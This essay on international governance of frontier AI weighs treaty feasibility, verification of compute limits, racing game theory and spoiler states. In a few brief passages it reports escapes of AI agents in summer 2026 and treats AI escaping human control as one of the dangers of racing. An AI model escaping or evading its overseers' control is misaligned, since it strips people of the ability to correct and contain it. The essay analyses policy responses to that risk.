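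Ball doubts that anyone could control all AI development, because the technology improves quickly and soon reaches people the state can't easily watch. He says total control is "not an option on the table", so he thinks it hardly matters whether it would be wise. He would aim instead for "a modicum of order" during the transition to advanced AI, after which a different regime may be necessary. He thinks international governance has serious shortcomings for that period, though he doesn't dismiss it outright.

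Ball's scheme needs an American statute and no foreign consent, so it must be more feasible than a treaty. It also attempts much less. A developer that dislikes the standards can stay out, and an American liability shield means little to a company in China. Ball estimates that a capability becomes about ten times cheaper within a year, so good conduct by the leading firms might give roughly a year's warning before many others had the same capability. His argument from the options already under consideration is fair as advice about what to pass now, but it would be circular as a reason to stop working on stronger designs, since options come under consideration partly because somebody proposes them.

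### Having a design ready

The usual reply to Leicht and Ball is that a crisis can make governments accept what they refused a month earlier, and that governments will then turn to whatever plan already exists. Leicht agrees and wants proposals "in the drawer" too, so he disagrees with the ambitious side mainly about how large those proposals should be.

He is surely right that ministers at two in the morning will not adopt fifteen articles and set up an inspectorate. But no adviser could work out overnight how many chips make a cluster worth inspecting, or how to confirm that someone has destroyed a cluster. People who write comprehensive treaties have to answer such questions, and ministers can use their answers without adopting the whole treaty. A comprehensive proposal may therefore be useful mostly for its parts, if they still do some good separately.

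Timing is a more serious problem for a plan to react. After each of Leicht's triggers, governments could still meet and bargain. But an agreement would be useless if the first unmistakable warning were itself an irreversible catastrophe. People who expect smaller warnings first can reasonably plan to wait for them, but that expectation is a forecast about the technology, which the study of diplomacy can't confirm.

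The escapes of AI agents in the summer of 2026 were alarming but not catastrophic, so they only partly tested whether a strong design and a scare are enough to produce ambitious policy. Governments responded quickly and narrowly, much as Leicht predicted. MIRI's draft treaty had been public since the previous November, so a shortage of strong designs did not hold them back. This is some evidence that a design and a scare are not enough, though a worse scare might have had a different effect.

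### When a long shot is worth taking

Hamlin points out that several actions may each be feasible alone but not together. Silva discusses a similar objection from the philosopher David Wiens, that a group campaigning to abolish the Electoral College may have no resources left to campaign on healthcare. Silva's answer is to judge each goal separately, then consider the combinations when deciding what to do.

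Suppose advocates are deciding whether to campaign for a strong treaty, worth 100 units of benefit, as well as a modest agreement worth 5. If they work only on the modest agreement, they have a 40% chance of getting it, so its expected value (the benefit multiplied by the chance) is 2. If they also campaign for the strong treaty, they have less time for the modest agreement, and some officials begin to suspect that it is a first step towards something worse. The chance of getting it falls to 15%, and its expected value falls to 0.75.

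The campaign for the strong treaty has therefore cost 1.25 units. Each percentage point of chance that it gives the strong treaty is worth one unit. If the benefits of the two agreements simply add up, and the strong treaty had no chance without the campaign, doing both pays once the strong treaty's chance exceeds 1.25%:

(0.40 − 0.15) × 5 ÷ 100 = 0.0125

This figure is low mainly because the strong treaty is assumed to be worth twenty times as much as the modest one. Different assumptions would change it considerably.

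| Assumption changed | Chance the strong treaty needs |
|---|---|
| None | 1.25% |
| The strong treaty is worth only 20 | 6.25% |
| The modest agreement is worth 40 | 10% |
| The strong treaty is as likely to do 80 units of harm as 100 of good | 12.5% |
| Advocates only prepare a design, and the modest agreement's chance falls to 39% | 0.05% |

Whether the benefits of the two agreements add up matters little here. If the strong treaty made the modest one redundant, and the chances of the two were independent, the strong treaty would need about a 1.26% chance to justify the campaign. The campaign's effect on the modest agreement's chance matters far more. Officials sometimes accept a small measure to head off a large one, and if the campaign left the modest agreement's chance at 40% or raised it, any chance of the strong treaty would justify the effort.

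The calculation should also count only the chance that the campaign adds. Suppose there is a 3% chance that a terrible accident would lead governments to adopt the strong treaty without the campaign, and campaigning raises the chance of adoption to 4%. The campaign gains one unit and loses 1.25, so it is a net loss even though 4% is well above the threshold.

Nobody can reliably tell a 1% chance of a treaty from a 2% chance, and the Delphi panel's five-point scale wasn't designed to make that distinction. A cautious person might also prefer a fairly good chance of a small benefit to a gamble with a higher expected value. The example can't establish whether a real campaign would be worthwhile, but it does show that a low chance of success is not, by itself, a reason to ask for less. The critic also has to show that the smaller agreement is worth a large fraction of what the larger one is worth,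 or that pursuing the larger one does real damage to the smaller one. The last row of the table suggests that merely preparing a design would have to do much more damage than seems likely before it became a reason to ask for less.

### The second best

The example assumes that an agreement is worth the same whatever else governments do. Economists have long known that this assumption can be badly wrong. *A Note on the Origins of The General Theory of Second Best* (Gradoz, 2025) illustrates the problem with a cook who has promised friends a chocolate cake and finds that she has no chocolate. She should buy a cake or make something else rather than follow the rest of the recipe.

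Richard Lipsey and Kelvin Lancaster gave a general proof of the idea in 1956. *The General Theory of Second Best Is More General Than You Think* (Wiens 2019) sets out their model, which has quantities x₁ to xₙ, a goal F to maximise and a limit G on which combinations are possible. At the best attainable point, the rate at which one quantity can replace another without reducing F must equal the rate at which G allows the exchange. In symbols, Fᵢ/Fₙ = Gᵢ/Gₙ for every quantity i, where Fᵢ and Gᵢ are the effects of a little more xᵢ on F and G.

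Now suppose something prevents this equality from holding for x₁. Lipsey and Lancaster proved that it is then generally a mistake to keep the equality for all the other variables, because at the best point still attainable the other equalities usually fail as well.

Lancaster's own illustration had three industries: a competitive one, a monopoly that the government couldn't change, and a monopoly that it could regulate. In an ideal economy, every price would equal the cost of producing one more unit. But if the first monopoly charges more than that, the regulated one should usually charge more too, since otherwise its product would be too cheap by comparison.

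Lipsey came to the subject through customs unions, whose members drop tariffs among themselves and keep them against outsiders. A customs union is a partial move toward free trade, yet it can leave its members worse off if they switch from a cheaper supplier outside the union to a more expensive one inside it.

The parts of a strong AI treaty also support each other. If the United States and China agreed to halt large training runs but left out inspections, a government that kept its word would stop while one that cheated secretly gained a lead. For the honest side, this could be worse than an open race. Ministers might also keep MIRI's limit on compute but drop its controversial limits on research. Companies would then have even more reason to find ways to train powerful models with less compute, and the compute limit might soon control very little.

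Supporters of expediency therefore cannot assume that enacting part of a good scheme will do at least a little good. Nor can supporters of ambition assume that, if their ideal treaty fails, the best remaining option is the one most like it.

However, the theorem does not imply that partial measures are usually harmful. Wiens stresses that only some kinds of obstacle produce the surprising result, and that under others the right adjustment is the expected one. Wiens (2016) had earlier argued that the theory does not in general refute steering reform towards an ideal, although it does require reformers to compare the effects their options would actually have. In *A Critique of Ng's Third-Best Theory*, Lipsey (2012) likewise says that the effect of any one policy change depends on its context.

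So each part needs its own check. Two governments would gain something from reporting accidents to each other even if they never limited training. A limit on training depends much more on other measures, such as inspections and chip tracking, and on rivals taking part. Leicht wants measures that work however much else governments accept. Measures that share information will meet that standard more easily than measures that restrict anyone. Unfortunately, the dangers that most worry the ambitious side probably call for restrictions.

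### What governments agreed to in 2026

Governments' actions are better evidence of what is feasible now than their statements, although much of their action on AI in 2026 consisted of statements. On 25 September, after a summit between Trump and Xi Jinping, Washington announced a channel for reporting AI incidents and a "Super Intelligence Dialogue", as Axios reported in *U.S. and China agree to 'super intelligence' dialogue amid AI tensions* (2026). China's statement the next day called it the "China-U.S. AI Dialogue". Both leaders evidently thought it worthwhile to be seen discussing the dangers with each other, but neither accepted any duty to change what his country's companies build. The incident channel was still not working in mid-November, which suggests that even a measure that demanded little of either side had a low priority.

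The November diplomacy followed the same pattern. VOA reported that Trump and Xi had agreed on human control of military AI. The agreement is welcome, but it requires little of either side, since commanders in both countries presumably want to remain in command. It would also be very hard to verify, because an outsider cannot easily tell whether an officer is making decisions or approving whatever the machine suggests. And because it concerns how armed forces use AI, it would not restrict the development of more powerful systems.

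In Shenzhen on 19 November, Xi called for coordination on AI. He had already rejected a slowdown, so he could make that call without giving anything up. It will mean more if Beijing names something it would stop doing in return. Still, the call makes it harder for Beijing to dismiss a concrete offer without considering it.

Trump's opposition to "any form of globalist regulation" is better evidence, because other governments can infer from it which proposals will fail while he is president. It rules out a world regulator with American support, but not every agreement on AI, since the United States and nine partners signed an accord on AI supply chains that same month. The administration seems willing to make deals that strengthen its position and unwilling to accept an authority above it, which fits well with Leicht's account of Washington. On Lawford-Smith's definition, Trump's opposition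 does not make a treaty infeasible for Trump himself. For everyone else it is a soft constraint that should loosen when his term ends in January 2029, though that may be too late.

The White House accord of 29 September is a matter of domestic politics, although people often mention it together with the diplomacy. Associated Press' *Trump says top tech firms have signed accord to 'self-police' AI development* (2026) describes an agreement between the president and leading AI companies that provides for internal controls, an external auditor and a committee of each company's board. The accord has no legal force. Ball's plan also relied on outside checks that companies could choose to accept, but it offered them legal protection in return and put the auditors under government supervision. The accord suggests that the companies no longer object to outside auditors in principle, but a voluntary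 promise can't show whether they would obey an auditor who told them to delay a valuable product.

Governments outside the two leading powers made the strongest statements. *A Call for Control of Frontier AI Models* (President of the Republic of Finland, 2026), published on 21 September, has 22 signatories representing 20 countries and the European Commission. Finland's president and prime minister both signed. The countries include Germany, Canada, Australia, Singapore, Kenya, South Africa and the United Arab Emirates. The United States, China, Britain and France were not on the published list, which remained open to others.

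The signatories want mandatory testing of frontier models before release, with independent evaluators who have enough access to judge the risks. They also ask members of the United Nations to "explore creating an international institution" that could set standards, enable verification and convene states when AI reaches certain levels of capability. Such an institution would have real authority, though the text gives it no power to punish anyone, but a promise to explore creating it commits members to little.

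The Call nevertheless weakens part of Leicht's argument. He had inferred that most governments did not grasp how important AI was, because they reacted quietly to the chip-export tiers. By September 2026, the leaders of several middle powers were publicly warning that development could outrun their ability to manage the risks. His claim that these countries lack leverage has held up better. Of the nine countries that Forethought wanted as founders of a joint AGI project, only Australia, Canada, Germany and the Netherlands signed the Call.

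It is feasible for these governments to set shared standards and a common system for reporting incidents without American or Chinese permission. They could not halt frontier development by agreeing among themselves, because very little of it happens on their territory. The Netherlands is a partial exception, because the Dutch company ASML makes machines that the most advanced chip factories need. A Dutch offer to restrict those machines as part of an AI agreement would have been much stronger evidence of political will than another signature.

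## State incentives: why governments refuse, join or break an agreement

A government can want everybody to slow down and still refuse to slow down itself. It may refuse because it fears that its rival will cheat or because it hopes to cheat, and these motives need different remedies. Reassurance can help if the government is afraid, but a government that is tempted to cheat has to be convinced that cheating would fail.

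### Fear and temptation

Scholars of international relations call the first problem the security dilemma. Steps a state takes to protect itself often make its neighbours less safe, and when those neighbours respond in kind, everyone ends up worse off. A country that buys missiles because it fears invasion cannot prove it will never use them to invade. Its neighbour sees the missiles and buys some too, which seems to confirm the first country's fear, even if neither country wants a war.

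In his classic 1978 account of the security dilemma, the political scientist Robert Jervis argued that it is mildest when defence is easier than attack and when defensive weapons look different from offensive ones. A border fortress is reassuring on both counts because it cannot be moved into a neighbouring country. With AI, defensive and offensive capabilities are hard to tell apart. A model that finds flaws in software can help its owner repair its own systems or break into someone else's, and a foreign government cannot tell which use is intended from the size of the data centre.

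Jervis used two simple games to show why states fail to cooperate. In a prisoner's dilemma, each side does better by racing, whatever the other does, yet if both race, they end up worse off than if both had held back. In the stag hunt, which comes from a story by Rousseau, hunters can catch a stag only together, but any of them can leave to catch a hare alone. Each would rather have a share of the stag, so a hunter leaves only if he doubts that the others will stay.

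Suppose two governments must each decide whether to race towards superintelligence or hold back. The numbers below show what each outcome is worth to the government choosing the row, and its rival faces the same choice.

| | Rival restrains | Rival races |
|---|---|---|
| Restrain | 4 | 0 |
| Race | 3 | 2 |

This is a stag hunt, because mutual restraint is the best outcome for both. If p is the chance that the rival restrains, restraint is worth 4p on average and racing is worth 3p + 2(1 − p). Restraint pays when

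4p > 3p + 2(1 − p), which means p > 2/3.

A government that prefers mutual restraint to every other outcome should therefore still race if it thinks its rival is 60% likely to show restraint, because racing would be worth 2.6 to it and restraint only 2.4.

If the value of racing alone rises from 3 to 5, the game becomes a prisoner's dilemma. Restraint would then be the better choice only if p exceeded 2, which is impossible because p is a probability. Even a government certain of its rival's restraint would get 5 by cheating and only 4 by keeping its word.

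Most of what Washington and Beijing agreed in 2026 was emergency lines, visits and public pledges. These can raise p, the probability a government assigns to the other side complying. That might be enough in the first game, where a government keeps an agreement it trusts, but it would not help in the second, where a government breaks the agreement even if it expects the other side to comply. It is hard to know which game each government is in, and they may not be in the same one. If Beijing values a lone victory at 3 and Washington values it at 5, Beijing would keep an agreement it trusted and Washington would break it.

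### How good detection has to be

An agreement can remove the temptation to cheat if cheating is likely enough to be caught. Suppose a state that cheats undetected gets 5, as before, while one that is caught gets only 1, because the other side retaliates before the cheater can finish. If d is the chance of detection, cheating on a compliant rival is worth d + 5(1 − d). Keeping the agreement is worth 4, which is at least as much as cheating once d reaches 25%.

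That is an encouragingly low figure, but it depends on the prize. If winning the race alone is worth W, the chance of detection has to be at least

(W − 4) ÷ (W − 1).

| Value of winning alone | Detection needed |
|---|---|
| 5 | 25% |
| 10 | 67% |
| 20 | 84% |
| 100 | 97% |

The larger the expected prize, the better verification must be. This is awkward for advocates of a strong treaty, who usually start by arguing that superintelligence would be very powerful. A government that believes it would be powerful but doubts it would be dangerous will conclude that the prize is enormous. In the collection by Kreps and colleagues, Karl Mueller advises a country that is leading the race to avoid overselling the military potential of AGI when its rival is insecure. He is mainly worried about provoking an attack, but following his advice would also make an agreement easier to keep. He admits that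 AI companies have strong reasons to oversell it, since extravagant claims attract investors.

Harsher punishment can make up for weaker detection. If a caught cheat gets −10 instead of 1, a detection rate of only 53% is enough to deter cheating for a prize of 20. Downs and colleagues reached a similar conclusion about deep agreements and heavy punishments, but their tariff game has many rounds, so a state that cheats in one can be punished in a later one. If superintelligence gave its owner lasting dominance, there might be no later round. Detection would then help only if it came early enough for someone to stop the project.

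A violation that takes longer can also be easier to catch, because inspectors can visit more times. If each visit has a 30% chance of finding a violation and the chances are independent, six visits have an 88% chance. The chances probably aren't independent, because whatever made the first visit fail may make the next one fail too. Still, the benefit of repeated visits is a reason to limit activities that are slow and bulky, such as the two-year training run that a small hidden cluster would need to break the limit in MIRI's draft treaty.

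Even if verification removes the temptation to cheat, a government may still fear that its rival will. With a prize of 5 and a 50% chance of detection, cheating on a compliant rival is worth 3 on average. The payoffs are then the same as in the first game, where a government needs to be two-thirds confident that its rival will comply. Verification should also reduce the fear, because early warning gives the honest side time to respond. If verification raised the value of restraining alone from 0 to 1, the confidence needed would fall from two-thirds to a half.

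All these payoffs are invented, and no cabinet could agree on real ones. The direction of each effect is more reliable than its size.

### Racing when everyone shares the danger

Unlike the games above, *Racing to the precipice* (Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman, 2013) models racers who choose how careful to be. Several teams compete to build the first powerful AI. Each team's capability is a random number between 0 and a maximum, μ, and each team chooses a safety level between 0 and 1. The team with the highest score, capability minus safety, wins. If the winner chose a safety level of 0.7, its project has a 70% chance of success and a 30% chance of disaster.

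Each team values its own success at 1, a rival's success at 1 − e, where e measures enmity, and a disaster at 0. When e is 1, a team considers a rival's success as bad as a disaster.

Suppose first that no team knows any team's capability, including its own. A team that gives up a little safety raises its chance of winning by the amount given up divided by μ. It also adds the same amount of risk in the cases where it would have won anyway, which are one in n if there are n teams. These effects balance when safety equals μ/(en), where e is the level of enmity, up to a maximum of 1. Teams are therefore less careful when there are more of them or when enmity is higher, and more careful when μ is large, because skill then matters more than cutting corners.

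The surprising finding is about information. Armstrong and colleagues also solved the model for teams that know only their own capability and for teams that know everyone's. Their formulas give these chances of disaster:

| Teams, enmity and μ | Nobody knows any capability | Each team knows its own | Everyone knows everyone's |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 teams, enmity 1, μ = 2 | 0% | 33% | 42% |
| 2 teams, enmity 0.5, μ = 2 | 0% | 19% | 23% |
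| 5 teams, enmity 1, μ = 2 | 60% | 67% | 67% |
| 2 teams, enmity 0.5, μ = 0.5 | 50% | 78% | 67% |

When everyone's capability is public, the leader can see how close the second team is and cuts its own safety just enough to stay ahead. A leader with a large lead can be careful, but close races are common enough to make the average outcome worse. The exception is the last row, where enmity is low and skill counts for little. There, public knowledge is safer than private knowledge, though total ignorance is still the safest.

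This result doesn't show that inspections would be harmful, because teams in the model can't make agreements, and they learn how capable their rivals are rather than whether anyone is breaking a promise. It does count against Kreps's suggestion that a more open race might be safer, although she is concerned about a war started by misjudgement, which the model leaves out. The result also suggests that inspectors should report whether a state is keeping to a limit and reveal as little as possible about how advanced its AI models are. Armstrong and colleagues add, however, that secrecy makes trust harder to build.

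Every team in the model knows how much risk it is taking and wants to avoid a disaster. *Against racing to AGI* (Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum, 2025) argues that states which understood the risks would see that racing is against their own interests. The paper responds to the view that the first country to get AGI will gain a decisive strategic advantage, meaning enough power to dominate the world. On that view, the race is a prisoner's dilemma. The paper starts there and revises the payoffs in three steps.

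| Payoff to one state | Starting point | After step 1 | After step 2 | After step 3 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Both restrain | 3 | 3 | 3 | 5 |
| Race alone | 4 | 4 | 3 | 3 |
| Both race | 2 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| Restrain alone | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |

Step 1 lowers the value of a mutual race because rushing increases several dangers. AI might escape human control, someone might misuse it to seize power, or a losing state might attack before its rival finished. A technical method for making AI obey its developers would address only the first danger. Racing would also weaken safety research, since a test that finds a model dangerous is of little use if competition keeps the developer from stopping.

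A government may gain less than it expects from winning an AI race. A small lead may not bring dominance, and a large one would be hard to keep if rivals could steal the leading model or sabotage the project. AI that rapidly improved itself might create a larger lead, but it would also raise the risk that nobody controlled the result.

Step 3 turns the game into a stag hunt by raising the value of mutual restraint, because states could use the time to cooperate on safety research, common rules and verification.

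Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum say that only the order of the payoffs matters. Only step 3 changes that order enough to produce a stag hunt. After step 1, racing is still better whatever the rival does. After step 2, racing is better against a racing rival and just as good as restraint against a restrained one, so a government still has no reason to hold back. Step 3 assumes that cooperation is available and works, which is much of what the expedient side doubts. But Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum's arguments support a stronger version of step 2. If the winner may well lose control of what it builds, winning alone could be worth less than mutual restraint even without the extra benefits of cooperation.

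The two-state game shows how much a shared danger could do. Take the tempting version, in which a lone winner gets 5, and suppose that any race, by one state or both, costs each of them an expected K through the risk of losing control. Mutual restraint is still worth 4, and every other outcome is worth K less than before. Restraint now pays when

p > 2 ÷ (1 + K).

A government needs to be 67% confident that its rival will show restraint if K is 2, but only 20% confident if K is 9. A large enough shared danger therefore turns the prisoner's dilemma into a stag hunt in which fairly distrustful governments could cooperate.

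If the rival is certain to race, however, racing is worth 2 − K and restraint is worth −K, so racing is better by 2 no matter how bad the disaster is. *Strategic Preemption Under Shared Catastrophic Risk* (2025) reaches a similar conclusion about races in which the winner gains a sizeable advantage. Its players race regardless of the size of the catastrophe, because the prospect of coming second reduces the value of waiting.

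Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum think that no state is certain to race, and that a state that starts racing makes its rival more likely to do the same. They take no position on what a state should do if its rival is certain to race. They also think there was no true AGI race in 2025, because governments were investing relatively little in frontier systems and many frontier models were free to download. But they cite a 2025 American action plan with "Winning the Race" in its title, which Beijing could understandably take literally.

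The choice depends largely on whether a second racer adds to the danger. If joining the race raised the expected loss by more than 2, restraint would be better even against a rival that was certain to race. That could happen if competition made both projects careless, as it does in the model by Armstrong and colleagues. If the first racer was going to be reckless anyway, joining would add less danger.

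*Are we Doomed to an AI Race?* (Roussel, Lauwaert and colleagues, including Dung, 2026) uses a mathematical model to argue that self-interest could drive countries towards a moratorium on superintelligence. Any such argument depends on governments believing in the danger. A government that puts K at 0.5 will cheat even if the true figure is 9. A government that correctly puts K at 9 will also race if it thinks its rival puts it at 0.5, because it will expect the rival to cheat. Kyle Chan reports that Chinese leaders do not see AI as an existential threat. If Washington believes him, that makes an agreement less likely, even if he is wrong.

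Mueller similarly argues that stability depends on what leaders believe about AGI, whether or not they are right. A treaty might therefore benefit more from evidence both governments trust about the danger, such as the results of joint tests, than from better drafting.

States could also try to reduce the reward for getting ahead without an agreement, by threatening to sabotage any project that gets too far ahead. Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum are undecided about this. The threat might gain time, but probably only while frontier training needs large data centres. A mistaken or exaggerated fear could also lead to missile strikes between nuclear powers.

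### The price of inspection

Governments rarely demand as much inspection as possible, even if better detection makes agreements easier to keep, because inspectors learn things they weren't sent to find. Andrew Coe and Jane Vaynman argued in 2020 that this is the main reason arms control has been so rare. Monitoring must reveal enough to show that a state is keeping its promise, but not so much that it leaves the state open to attack. Their cases include Iraq after the 1991 Gulf War, where the government had reason to fear that inspections for forbidden weapons would also show its enemies what to bomb.

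In the game with a prize of 20, where detection has to reach 84%, suppose inspections expose secrets worth x to each state. A state that cheats also has to admit inspectors, so the exposure does not change the temptation to cheat. But it reduces the value of the agreement from 4 to 4 − x, and a state that gets less than 2 would prefer an open race.

| Inspections | Chance of detection | Loss from exposure | Result |
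|---|---|---|---|
| Light | 60% | 0.5 | States sign, then cheat |
| Moderate | 90% | 1.5 | States sign and comply |
| Total | 99% | 2.5 | States refuse to sign |

An agreement is possible here only because the moderate option exists. Whether such an option exists for a real technology depends partly on two characteristics that Vaynman and Tristan Volpe use to sort cases. The first is how easily outsiders can tell military uses from civilian ones. If they can't, inspectors need a closer look. The second is how widely armies and businesses use the technology. If its use is widespread, a closer look also reveals a great deal about other things.

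| | Few uses | Many uses |
|---|---|---|
| Military use easy to recognise | Long-range missiles from about 1970 | Warships |
| Military use hard to recognise | Nuclear fuel production | Anti-satellite weapons |

In 1964 the United States and the Soviet Union discussed a freeze on long-range missiles, but Soviet missiles and space rockets used the same boosters and launch sites. The Americans wanted to inspect both, the Soviets refused, and the talks failed. By the early 1970s the missiles sat in underground silos, while space rockets had grown larger and launched from well-known sites. Satellites could now tell them apart, so the United States stopped asking for inspections, and the two countries signed their first agreement limiting missiles.

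A plant that enriches uranium for power stations can also enrich it for bombs, so its purpose is hard to judge from a distance. States nevertheless let inspectors into these plants, partly because nuclear facilities are separate from the rest of the economy and the armed forces. In 1967, West German officials worried that the Soviets would use inspectors for industrial espionage, but only against the nuclear industry. They also saw an advantage in letting Moscow confirm that West Germany wasn't building a bomb.

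Warships are easy to recognise by their guns and armour, and the naval treaties of 1922 and 1930 relied on each country's own intelligence instead of inspectors. Shipyard inspections would have exposed other military and commercial secrets.

Anti-satellite weapons posed both problems. A spacecraft that can approach a satellite to repair it can also approach to destroy it, and by the 1970s satellites served many military and commercial purposes. The superpowers held three sets of talks between 1978 and 1989, and all failed. During the first, the Soviets repeatedly asked to count the American Space Shuttle as a weapon. The Reagan administration told Congress in 1984 that a comprehensive ban would be impossible to verify, and that the disclosures needed to check compliance could create "an unacceptable risk".

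The scheme explains these cases well, but other explanations are possible. The 1972 missile agreement was easy to check, but it demanded little of either side, so the superpowers might have signed it even if their satellites had been worse. Something "easy to recognise" can also be missed, since most of Japan's breaches of the naval limits went undetected.

In the collection by Kreps and colleagues, Vaynman and Volpe place AI in the worst category for arms control, which they call a "dead zone". Military and civilian AI are often nearly identical, and both are spreading into almost everything. Checking compliance with an agreement could expose training data, algorithms and military weaknesses. Their proposed cartel is meant to move AI towards a better category by requiring distinct hardware or safety protocols for military systems. That might work for drones, but it would do less for a general-purpose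 model that the same company sells to hospitals and armed forces.

They are surely right about an agreement that restricts military AI but lets civilian AI continue. A cap on large training runs is different because it would apply to hospitals and armies alike. Inspectors would have to distinguish a large training run from other uses of the same chips, but they would not have to work out what the model was for. Making that distinction is also difficult, but it is a question about physical equipment. Inspections could still expose secrets, since data centres hold those of everybody who rents them. A cap on training therefore seems closer to limits on warships than to limits on anti-satellite weapons, but only if inspectors can recognise the forbidden activity without examining everything else.

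### What inspectors could check

*Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* (Scher and Thiergart, 2024) surveys ways to check where chips are, whether known chips are carrying out a large training run, and whether the model a state submits for testing is the one it uses. The paper assumes strong political will for an agreement and a well-resourced government trying to get around it.

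Locating chips is the most straightforward task. Inspectors could immediately visit declared data centres, count the chips and install cameras to check that none are removed. Chips that reported their own location would make these visits unnecessary, but they would probably need better protection against tampering than chips had in 2024. Scher and Thiergart prefer tracking chips from the factory to searching for secret data centres, because few companies make the chips and hidden sites may be difficult to find.

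Checking what the chips are doing is harder. An operator could keep a record of all its computing, and inspectors could repeat a sample of the work to verify it. They would have to do this in a data centre that both governments trusted with their secrets, and no such place exists yet. A simpler method would be to limit the connections between chips. Groups of 128, for example, could have fast links within the group and slow links to the outside, which would be fast enough to answer users' questions but too slow for efficient training across many groups. This would require physical access and minor changes to existing equipment, but no access to anyone's code.

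Secure areas on a chip, running only software that both sides had approved, could let inspectors test a model without seeing it or revealing their tests to the developer. Early versions seemed close in 2024, though perhaps not secure enough to withstand a major intelligence agency. But confirming that inspectors have the right model helps little if nobody knows how to test it for the dangers that matter, and the science of testing was still immature. Interviews and whistleblower protection could support all these checks, and neither needs new technology.

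Scher and Thiergart concluded that the vast majority of the methods they surveyed needed years of research, but they thought verifying many agreements was likely feasible even if the need arose very soon. These claims are consistent because physical access can often substitute for missing technology. Governments could have adequate verification early if they let foreign inspectors into their data centres, but this kind of exposure has made them refuse in the past. The optimism is therefore about what engineers and inspectors could do with permission, and is little evidence that governments would give it.

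*Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* (Ansari, 2026), a more recent assessment, is more pessimistic about the technology. It rates twenty mechanisms from "currently deployable" to "speculative" and finds that those most needed for treaties are among the least mature. Its ratings of five ways to monitor chips show this pattern.

| Method | What it can establish | Readiness |
|---|---|---|
| Cloud companies' billing records | Who used how many chips, and for how long | Deployable now |
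| Electricity use | That a site is doing a great deal of computing | Deployable now; identifying AI needs other evidence |
| Software that classifies computing jobs | Whether a job looks like AI training | Deployable now with a cooperative operator |
| Identity checks on customers | Who is renting the chips, and for what stated purpose | Near-term |
| Meters built into chips | How much computing a chip has done | Needs research and development |

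The classifying software has identified AI training with 95% accuracy across ten kinds of model, a figure that isn't comparable with the 84% in the earlier game. The operators in these tests had no reason to mislead anyone, and researchers have not systematically tested the software against a government that has one. Even accurate software can raise many false alarms. If it flagged 5% of innocent jobs, inspectors who checked 1,000 of them would have about 50 accusations to investigate. Each investigation would require a closer look at confidential work, and a few might cause a diplomatic crisis.

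Meters in the chips are promising because they could report a total without revealing the work behind it. One design would take up less than 1% of the area of an H100. Ansari cites an estimate that leading chip companies would need 18 months to four years to develop such mechanisms and four more years to get them into enough chips. Had the work begun when he published in April 2026, the meters would have been widespread between late 2031 and 2034. He worries that by then chip production will be less concentrated and so harder to supervise. Scher and Thiergart were more hopeful about a related device, which they thought engineers could design and test in under two years and then attach to existing chips. This would avoid the wait for new chips, but nobody had built the device when they made the estimate.

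The device is a separate, tamper-resistant processor that monitors an AI chip and can confirm or limit what it does. In *International Security Applications of Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees*, Aarne and Petrie (2025) consider how rival governments could come to trust it. Each bloc might make its own version, and every chip would carry both and lock if they gave conflicting results. They suggest, as an illustration, that this could raise the extra cost of a chip from 5% to 10%. An international body would also oversee production and examine a random sample of finished devices. If it examined one in a thousand, it would have a 63% chance of detecting a batch of 1,000 tampered devices. Examining about one in 540 would raise that chance to 84%. The extra cost seems affordable given what companies already spend on chips, but agreeing on the design and letting foreign staff into the factories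 would probably be harder.

Aarne and Petrie also model whether states would keep a comprehensive agreement built on these devices, and find that it could be stable under reasonable assumptions. They acknowledge that their payoffs are simplistic and that states in the model face all-or-nothing choices. The two-state game suggests why the finding is plausible. A defector whose chips immediately report forbidden work, or refuse to do it, gains less of a head start before others respond. If that reduced the prize from 20 to 8, the chance of detection needed to deter defection would fall from 84% to 57%.

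All of this research can proceed without a treaty. Scher and Thiergart point out that many of the same mechanisms would help a government regulate its own companies, so the early work could be worth funding even if the United States and China never agreed to inspect each other.

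## Spoiler states: whether one refusal defeats an agreement

Suppose the United States, China and nearly everyone else stopped training frontier models, and one capable government carried on. If the aim was that nobody should build superintelligence, that government could defeat it alone. This is perhaps the most common objection to a strong AI treaty, and it has three premises:

1. At least one state will refuse to join, cheat or leave.
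2. One is enough to defeat the agreement's purpose.
3. The other states can neither buy its cooperation nor stop it.

A state's refusal can defeat an agreement only if the state is also able to do what the agreement bans and is hard to bribe or pressure into complying. Fifty countries could refuse to sign a ban on frontier training and do it little damage if none of them had the chips. A country with some chips might be easy to pay off or cut off.

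### What a spoiler is

The political scientist Stephen Stedman introduced the term "spoiler" in a 1997 article about civil wars. A later version, *Spoiler Problems in Peace Processes* (Stedman 2000), defines spoilers as leaders and parties who think an emerging peace threatens their power, world view and interests, and who use violence to undermine it. After one spoiler, Jonas Savimbi, the leader of the Angolan rebel movement UNITA, rejected the result of an election in 1992, about 300,000 people died in the renewed war.

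Stedman sorted spoilers mainly by what they want. A limited spoiler wants something specific, such as a share of power or safety for its followers, but may make heavy sacrifices to get it. A total spoiler wants all the power and will not change its mind. A greedy spoiler wants more when the likely losses and risks are low and less when they are high. He classed Mozambique's RENAMO rebels as limited, Cambodia's Khmer Rouge as total and UNITA as greedy.

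He also described three ways to deal with them. Inducement gives the spoiler what it asks for. Socialisation sets rules for acceptable behaviour, then uses rewards, penalties and persuasion to get the spoiler to follow them. Coercion punishes the spoiler or reduces its ability to do damage. Stedman recommended inducement for limited spoilers and long-term socialisation for greedy ones, since a greedy spoiler that receives concessions may ask for more. Total spoilers call bluffs, so he thought the only options were to defeat them or to go ahead without them while protecting everyone who had joined. He called the second option the "departing-train" strategy. The United Nations used it in Cambodia, where it held an election that the Khmer Rouge boycotted.

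The types carry over to AI reasonably well. A government that stays out of a treaty because it expects its rival to cheat is like a limited spoiler, and better inspections might satisfy it. A government that would take a lead if it could get one easily is greedy. One determined to own superintelligence alone would be a total spoiler. The types are hard to tell apart. Stedman points out that a party that stalls may be afraid, may want a better deal, or may have signed only to gain time. A new leader can also change a party's type, as in Zimbabwe, where a settlement became possible only after Abel Muzorewa replaced Ian Smith.

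His remedies are harder to apply here. They depend on what he calls custodians, outsiders such as the United Nations who oversee the peace and can reward or punish the parties. Washington and Beijing have no custodian above them. If one of them is the spoiler, its rival has to act as custodian, and the spoiler will probably see every penalty as an attempt to win the race.

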